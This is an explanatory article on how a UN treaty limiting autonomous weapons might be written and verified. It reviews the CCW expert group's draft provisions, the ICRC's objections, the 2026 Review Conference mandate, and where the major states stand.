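For a treaty on autonomous weapons, whether a weapon can attack without a human command would be a better test than whether it uses AI. Even a reliable test for AI would not show whether a weapon was autonomous. As A News notes, some autonomous weapons do not use AI, while a remotely piloted drone may use AI only to steady its camera.

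### What the UN texts would limit

Since the 2010s, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 30 days between 2024 and 2026 negotiating possible elements of an agreement.

GGE on LAWS's provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025), came closest to measurable limits in its list of ways to control a weapon's effects.

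| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Possible unit | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit duration | Minutes or hours | The maximum |
| Limit geographical scope | Square kilometres | The maximum |
| Limit the number of engagements | Attacks per mission | The maximum |
| Limit types of targets | Categories on a list | The list |
| Allow deactivation "in a timely manner" | Seconds after a command | The maximum |
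| Ensure effects can be "anticipated and limited" | Error rate in tests | The acceptable rate |
| Ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | None | What counts as control |

The first four rows cover quantities or categories that negotiators could turn into a rule, such as 30 minutes, 10 square kilometres, one attack or armoured vehicles only. The draft contains no such values and uses "should" for most of these measures. It provides for national legal reviews and internal investigations, but not for declarations or foreign inspections. Many of its limits would apply during war, when inspectors have the least access. For example, investigators could weigh the remains of a drone's warhead but might never learn whether a person had approved the attack.

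In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the group's latest draft had dropped a rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such targets are less likely to have become civilian by the time a weapon strikes. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be carrying commuters by the afternoon. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked.

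The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but accused Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute because of a few delegations, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The quantities in the December draft are therefore best read as proposals that later negotiators may not adopt.

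The group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons. In an unofficial United Nations transcript, its chair says the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers' purpose, so an army could not exempt a weapon by promising to keep a human in charge. He also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that personnel have chosen and attacking a class of targets from which the weapon selects. A weapon sent to attack any tank it finds would still count as autonomous. The description could become part of a counting rule, but inspectors would first need a way to establish what the software can do, and an update could add a capability after they visit.

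### Where the main states stand

The parties held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Human rights groups had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

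About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. InfoCom reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, which was enough to prevent it because the convention works by consensus. Lex International, an organisation cited in news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, also counts India among the main opponents and names Brazil, Ireland and Norway among the states pressing for negotiations. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attribute the divisions to geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries.

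At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. That position rules out a common numerical limit. China supported developing rules within the convention through a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain also preferred to continue within the convention and called for a mandate with broad support. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol at once.

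Türkiye's position is the most directly relevant to verification. Its delegate accepted the experts' work on the understanding that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. If a future agreement kept that condition, inspectors could not read the code in Mittelsteadt's verification zones or retrain a declared model, but they could still examine a weapon's hardware and compare fingerprints of its software.
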